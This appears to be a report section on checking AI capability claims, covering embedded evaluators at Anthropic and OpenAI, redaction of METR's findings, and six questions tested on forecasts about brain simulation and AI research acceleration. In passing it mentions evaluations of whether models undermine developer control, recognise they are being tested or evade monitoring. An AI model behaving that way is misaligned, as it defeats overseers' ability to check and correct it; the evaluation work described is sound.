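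Independent replication, the usual check in science, is difficult for the largest AI models because only a few companies could afford to repeat the training, and those companies don't publish their training methods. Outsiders can more easily repeat an analysis. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted DeepMind's scaling law using data they reconstructed from a chart in the original paper, and found that DeepMind's stated margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

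Some results are hard to find but easy to repeat. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* announced that one of the company's models had worked out where certain unexplained numbers in American encryption standards came from. Some people had suspected the National Security Agency chose them to create a secret weakness. Claude found they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result, as he explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Like a formal proof, his reproduction confirms the answer but not how the model reached it.

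Outsiders can also test a product that is on sale. Thais gives the example of Buolamwini and Gebru, who in 2018 examined commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Thais writes that the study was essential in pushing the companies to improve. Outsiders cannot check a company's unreleased models this way, or its records of how fast its research is going.

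### Evaluators inside the companies

Placing outside evaluators within a company is meant to fill that gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the finished model is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, and a model may recognise that someone is testing it.

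In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported a month later that both companies had sought considerable control over publication. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. The information a company most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model.

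On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's reports. It can, however, require the team to remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

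METR's first major result from inside Anthropic came on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

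METR's figure of about twice the earlier rate comes partly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

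METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't examine it themselves. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

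Redactions on this scale can be avoided. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their best internal models, and METR stated that, except where noted, its redactions left out nothing that mattered to its conclusions. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Evidence about how fast a company is improving its models is more valuable to competitors, so capability claims may be harder to check publicly than safety claims. The forecasters who moved their date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 relied heavily on METR's estimate, but they could not have seen most of the best evidence for it.

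METR can publish criticism, however. In May 2026 it released a review concluding that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published both the original and updated reviews with an explanation of the differences. The Flagship jury, by contrast, was anonymous, and nobody outside could see its reasoning.

On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors of its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

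| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | Studies the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans to test its monitoring |
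| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception |

All four are checking safety. None has the job of checking how capable OpenAI's models are or how close they are to general intelligence.

Under the publishing terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same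 access as employees.

Both companies choose their evaluators and could end the arrangement, so even evaluators who take no money risk losing the access they need if they displease a company. They are still in a better position than the Human Brain Project's advisory boards, on which Markram himself sat, because METR's staff answer to their own organisation and can publish under its name.

Amodei compared the plan to banking, in which government examiners sometimes work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that the comparison breaks down because examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force out its managers, whereas AI evaluators can only investigate and report. She thought that evaluators whom a company selects and can ignore would look much like an internal compliance department.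 She also acknowledged that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks.

A law could give evaluators a firmer position. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Developers could no longer go without evaluators, but they would still be the ones hiring them. The assessments would cover catastrophic risks, so a company could still claim to be close to general intelligence without anyone having to check.

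## Six questions for a capability claim, tried on three examples

Someone who can't inspect a company's computers can still examine the reasoning behind its claims. The history of the brain projects suggests six questions for doing so. They are this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tried them on a large sample of past claims.

- Is the thing measured the thing claimed? Blue Brain measured electrical activity, but Markram promised a brain.
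- Do intermediate results exist that a doubter would accept? A simulated insect that learned would have been one.
- Which inputs are missing, and can money buy them? Markram could buy computers, but nobody could sell him the wiring of a human cortex.
- Is the goal fixed in writing and scored by someone else? The Human Brain Project changed its goal several times and measured much of its own progress.
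- How did earlier forecasts made the same way turn out? Forecasts of computing power have a much better record than dates for artificial minds.
- What result would count against the claim? If nothing would, evidence in its favour means little.

The answers have to rest on what people knew when they made the claim, or the questions will only repeat the outcome.

Two of the three claims below are optimistic and one is sceptical. In 2009 Markram promised to simulate a human brain within ten years. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that AI might set off a burst of basic advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics. He thought this was conceivable as early as 2027, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The sceptical claim is that current methods cannot reach general intelligence, however much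 developers scale them up.

| Question | Markram, 2009 | OpenAI on 2027 | The doubters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the thing measured the thing claimed? | No | Partly. Loss measures prediction, but the claim is about discoveries | No. Tests show what today's models can't do, not what later ones never will |
| Are there intermediate results a doubter would accept? | Only for electrical activity | Yes in mathematics, fewer in AI research | Some, but models have overtaken many |
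| Which inputs are missing, and can money buy them? | Biological measurements, which money could not buy in time | Mostly computing and experiments, which it can buy | An unnamed new idea |
| Is the goal written down and scored by others? | A date, but no test and no scorer | Neither a threshold nor a scorer | Neither term has an agreed definition |
| How did similar forecasts turn out? | Badly for minds, well for computing | Mostly right in direction, hard to score | Often wrong about particular limits |
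| What would count against it? | Only the passing of the date | Almost nothing, as worded | Success with today's methods, if someone lists them first |

### Markram's promise, judged by what people knew in 2009

Most of the six questions about Markram's claim could have been answered when he made it. Blue Brain's model of one column produced realistic waves, but a doubter could accept that and still question whether the waves led to thought. Sandberg and Bostrom had already published a better series of steps, and early forecasts of thinking machines had a poor record.

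### A burst of pretraining advances in 2027

Pachocki bases his statement on an analogy with mathematics. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. GPT-3.5 had a pretraining loss of about 0.99 on the company's test text, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. When the loss fell to about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the staff's chat threads. Pachocki argues that pretraining research could reach a similar point, after which AI would find better training methods faster than people have.

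The loss record doesn't measure that, because it shows only how well each model predicts text, not who thought of the improvements. Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a finished model can do. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's figures give GPT-4.5 a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score for general capability, 137 against 149. Kaplan also wants companies to track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last of these would come closest to testing Pachocki's statement.

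There are some intermediate results. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. One researcher on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining said the key insight came out of discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another said their own idea worked only after Codex suggested changes. These accounts show that AI contributes, but it is hard to divide the credit between the researchers and Codex.

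Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, adds that Anthropic reported Claude leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. He also notes that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of agent use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. This spending measures how much researchers use the agents, which could rise faster than the benefit they get from them. Epoch AI's October test counts most against the claim, because the models tested failed to match a recent human training method.

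Patel makes the best argument for extending the analogy. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of proved conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mainly want methods that work, even if nobody knows why they work. Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

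Patel is persuasive about what companies want but less so about testing. A computer can check a proof with little computation, so a model can make thousands of wrong attempts. A training idea needs an experiment, and some ideas that help a small model fail in a large one. A burst of advances could therefore be slower in pretraining than in mathematics, even if the models were equally good at both.

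Money can buy many of the missing inputs, starting with better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. The newer text was worth a 12-fold increase in computation and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the total is

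12 × 3.7 ≈ 44

or the same result for about 1/44 of the computation. Selecting and cleaning text is the sort of patient work that companies can pay for, and Raschka expects some future gains to come from similarly dull decisions, such as how much code to include.

But the largest models in that experiment used 10¹⁹ operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That limit is ten million times what the experiment's largest models used, so the split between data and recipes could be quite different for models near it. McCandlish's disclosure also suggests that trying an idea at nearly full size takes less compute than outsiders had assumed, which makes a burst of advances more plausible.

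Nobody has set a fixed goal. Pachocki published the loss figures mainly to propose common limits, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that he named no adjudicator in his post. They think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test text, with auditors reading each company's training code to catch tricks. OpenAI currently measures loss on a sample of its own code, which only OpenAI can use. Pachocki also did not define an avalanche, so two people could disagree about whether one had happened in 2027.

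OpenAI's earlier forecasts are also too vague to score, because they say "soon" and "medium term" instead of giving dates. When models could do tasks that take a person a little over an hour, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that systems would "soon" do days or weeks of work. METR's figure of up to 27 hours is more than three working days, so models have reached the lower end of that range on benchmark tasks, though OpenAI's agents manage much less on its internal research. In April 2026, Pachocki promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reported. The mathematical results that followed suggest he was right.

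Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect takes one to three times as long as they think. Pachocki wrote about 13 months before the end of 2027, so the rule gives 13 to 39 months, or between the end of 2027 and early 2030. He said only that 2027 was conceivable, so none of those dates would prove him wrong.

Someone could use the loss figures to make the statement testable. Pachocki expects new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which is 0.06 to 0.08 below 0.76, and how long it takes to get there depends on how fast the loss falls.

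| Rate of fall per year | Period it comes from | Time from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 2022 to early 2026 | 2.7 to 3.6 years |
| 0.05 | Rough average, late 2022 to November 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 years |
| 0.156 | Since February 2026 | 5 to 6 months |

At the latest rate, OpenAI could reach that range in 2027 without any avalanche, so reaching it would be weak evidence for the statement. For stronger evidence, the loss would have to fall clearly faster than 0.156 a year, and outsiders would need to know that AI found many of the methods responsible. A return to the old rate through 2027, despite heavy use of AI researchers, would count against the statement.

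Even this test could miss real progress. Nobody knows how low the loss on OpenAI's test can go, and near that limit a series of excellent discoveries might barely reduce it. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the forecast about pretraining could fail even though AI research sped up.

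### The doubters' claim

Doubters make at least two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that scale alone won't be enough, has decent support, because new methods supplied much of the recent progress, and McCandlish's figure for training computation adds to that support. The second, that current methods cannot get there at all, is a far stronger claim and does about as badly on the six questions as Markram's promise.

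Tests of today's models can't establish what the same methods could produce with more training on judgement or with scarcer resources. METR's *Notes* includes a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML. People who believe in scaling should accept both results as evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate what current models can do.

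The missing input is usually a new idea, such as the learning from consequences that Sutton wants. Reinforcement learning already provides this in a limited way. A doubter makes a useful forecast only if they name the missing ability precisely, because developers can then try to prove the forecast wrong. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that the remaining gap is knowledge of particular fields, software connections and experiments, all of which money can buy. He has an obvious interest in this view, and he names no test either.

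Doubters have often been wrong about particular limits, as Marcus was. Others described the present correctly but misjudged how long it would last. OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which partly supports what Caputo wrote in 2025 about a wall in pretraining, but the loss has since fallen steeply. 机器之心 notes that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than earlier models and is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2.

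The definitions cause the most trouble. Belsunces Gonçalves describes general intelligence as "lacking clear definition or technical feasibility". These criticisms are in tension, since it is hard to show that something undefined is infeasible. "Current methods" is equally vague. If every success is classed as the product of a new method, no success can refute the claim. Defenders of scaling do the reverse when they count every new method as more scale.

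Both sides could settle much of this by writing down a list of methods and choosing a set of jobs and an outside judge. The list might include next-token pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time, as companies used them at the end of 2026. If a system built only from the listed methods did most of the jobs as well as professionals, the doubters would be wrong. If developers kept enlarging such systems for several years and scores on the jobs stopped rising, the doubters would have good evidence, though not proof that the methods could never work.

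### Checking the questions against hindsight

The Human Genome Project would have done well on most of the six questions. Its scientists measured the same thing they had promised, a DNA sequence, and could buy the faster machines they needed. A doubter could check each finished stretch by sequencing the same DNA again, and a missed deadline or a high error rate would have counted against the plan. The hopes of curing mental illness would have failed, because the project did not measure progress toward a cure.

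Graphene is a better check in one respect, because it won the same contest as the Human Brain Project. It promised applications that people could count, and Frégnac credits its success mostly to being an engineering project organised like an industrial one. He reports that its 17 spin-off companies raised more than €130 million in private money. The jury's criteria did not distinguish between the two proposals, but asking what each team would measure might have.

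This agreement is partly circular because the questions come from the same histories. AI is a more independent test, and someone who dismissed every ambitious AI forecast in early 2025 would have been wrong about FrontierMath, the revenue of the leading companies and a Millennium Prize problem.

The Brier score shows when such a rule is sensible. Suppose a sceptic gives every ambitious claim a 5% chance, and a fraction f of them come true. The sceptic's average score is

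0.9025 × f + 0.0025 × (1 − f) = 0.0025 + 0.9 × f

which beats the 0.25 of someone who always answers 50% as long as f is below 0.275. Blanket distrust therefore works when fewer than about 27% of the claims come true. That may well hold for promises like Markram's, but it did not hold for recent forecasts about tasks that a computer can check.

The six questions would have distinguished these cases better than general distrust. A forecast about FrontierMath has a fixed test, frequent results and inputs that companies can buy. Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Musk's about robotaxis both fail the first question, because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job and giving a good demonstration is only part of what a robotaxi must do.

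### Where the questions give no clear answer

The mathematics forecast is the hardest case. In December 2024 models had only recently become good at school competitions, and the survey's median researcher expected a major open problem to be solved in about 2054. Patel describes models winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, solving minor open problems early in 2026, and then solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In hindsight, the earlier steps are convincing intermediate results, but at the time nobody knew whether solving competition problems and proving famous conjectures were degrees of one ability or separate abilities. Markram had assumed that progress on simulating columns would carry over to whole brains, and he was wrong.

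Outside scorers can also give different answers. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of Lean. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the statement and the proof were correct. 虎嗅网 reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, still listed the problem as unsolved under its own rules. A forecast therefore has to name its scorer as well as its goal.

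It is also getting harder to say what money can buy. If AI researchers can supply the new ideas that doubters say are missing, money may be able to buy those ideas.

Adding up the answers would also be a mistake, because the questions have no natural weights. One bad answer can be enough to defeat a claim, as the missing biology was for Markram's, while a vague goal may only make a true forecast impossible to score. The answers show only how well a claim is supported, and a poorly supported claim can still come true.

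### Comparisons in print

In a 2008 comparison, Sandberg and Bostrom favoured brain emulation over AI because emulation had a better-defined goal, but AI progressed faster. Their mistake suggests that frequent intermediate results deserve more weight than a precise final goal.

Frégnac's comparison with the "AI winter" concerned money and reputation, but his explanation of what went wrong in the Human Brain Project is more relevant to scaling. He thinks simulating a whole brain proved harder than expected because researchers lacked new concepts and the technology was limited. A doubter could similarly argue that more computers will not make up for AI's lack of a theory of intelligence.

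Patel argues the opposite for AI, saying that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. One of his examples is the transformer, the network design published in 2017 that modern language models use. He cites the researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented it two years earlier, since many of the ideas behind it were already known.

Both can be right about their own fields. An AI developer who doesn't understand why a new design works can still see that its loss is lower and keep it. Blue Brain's modellers had no score for how close a model was to a mind, so without a theory they could not tell whether adding another ion channel or cell type helped. AI developers lose that advantage wherever they have no reliable score, as in designing good evaluations.
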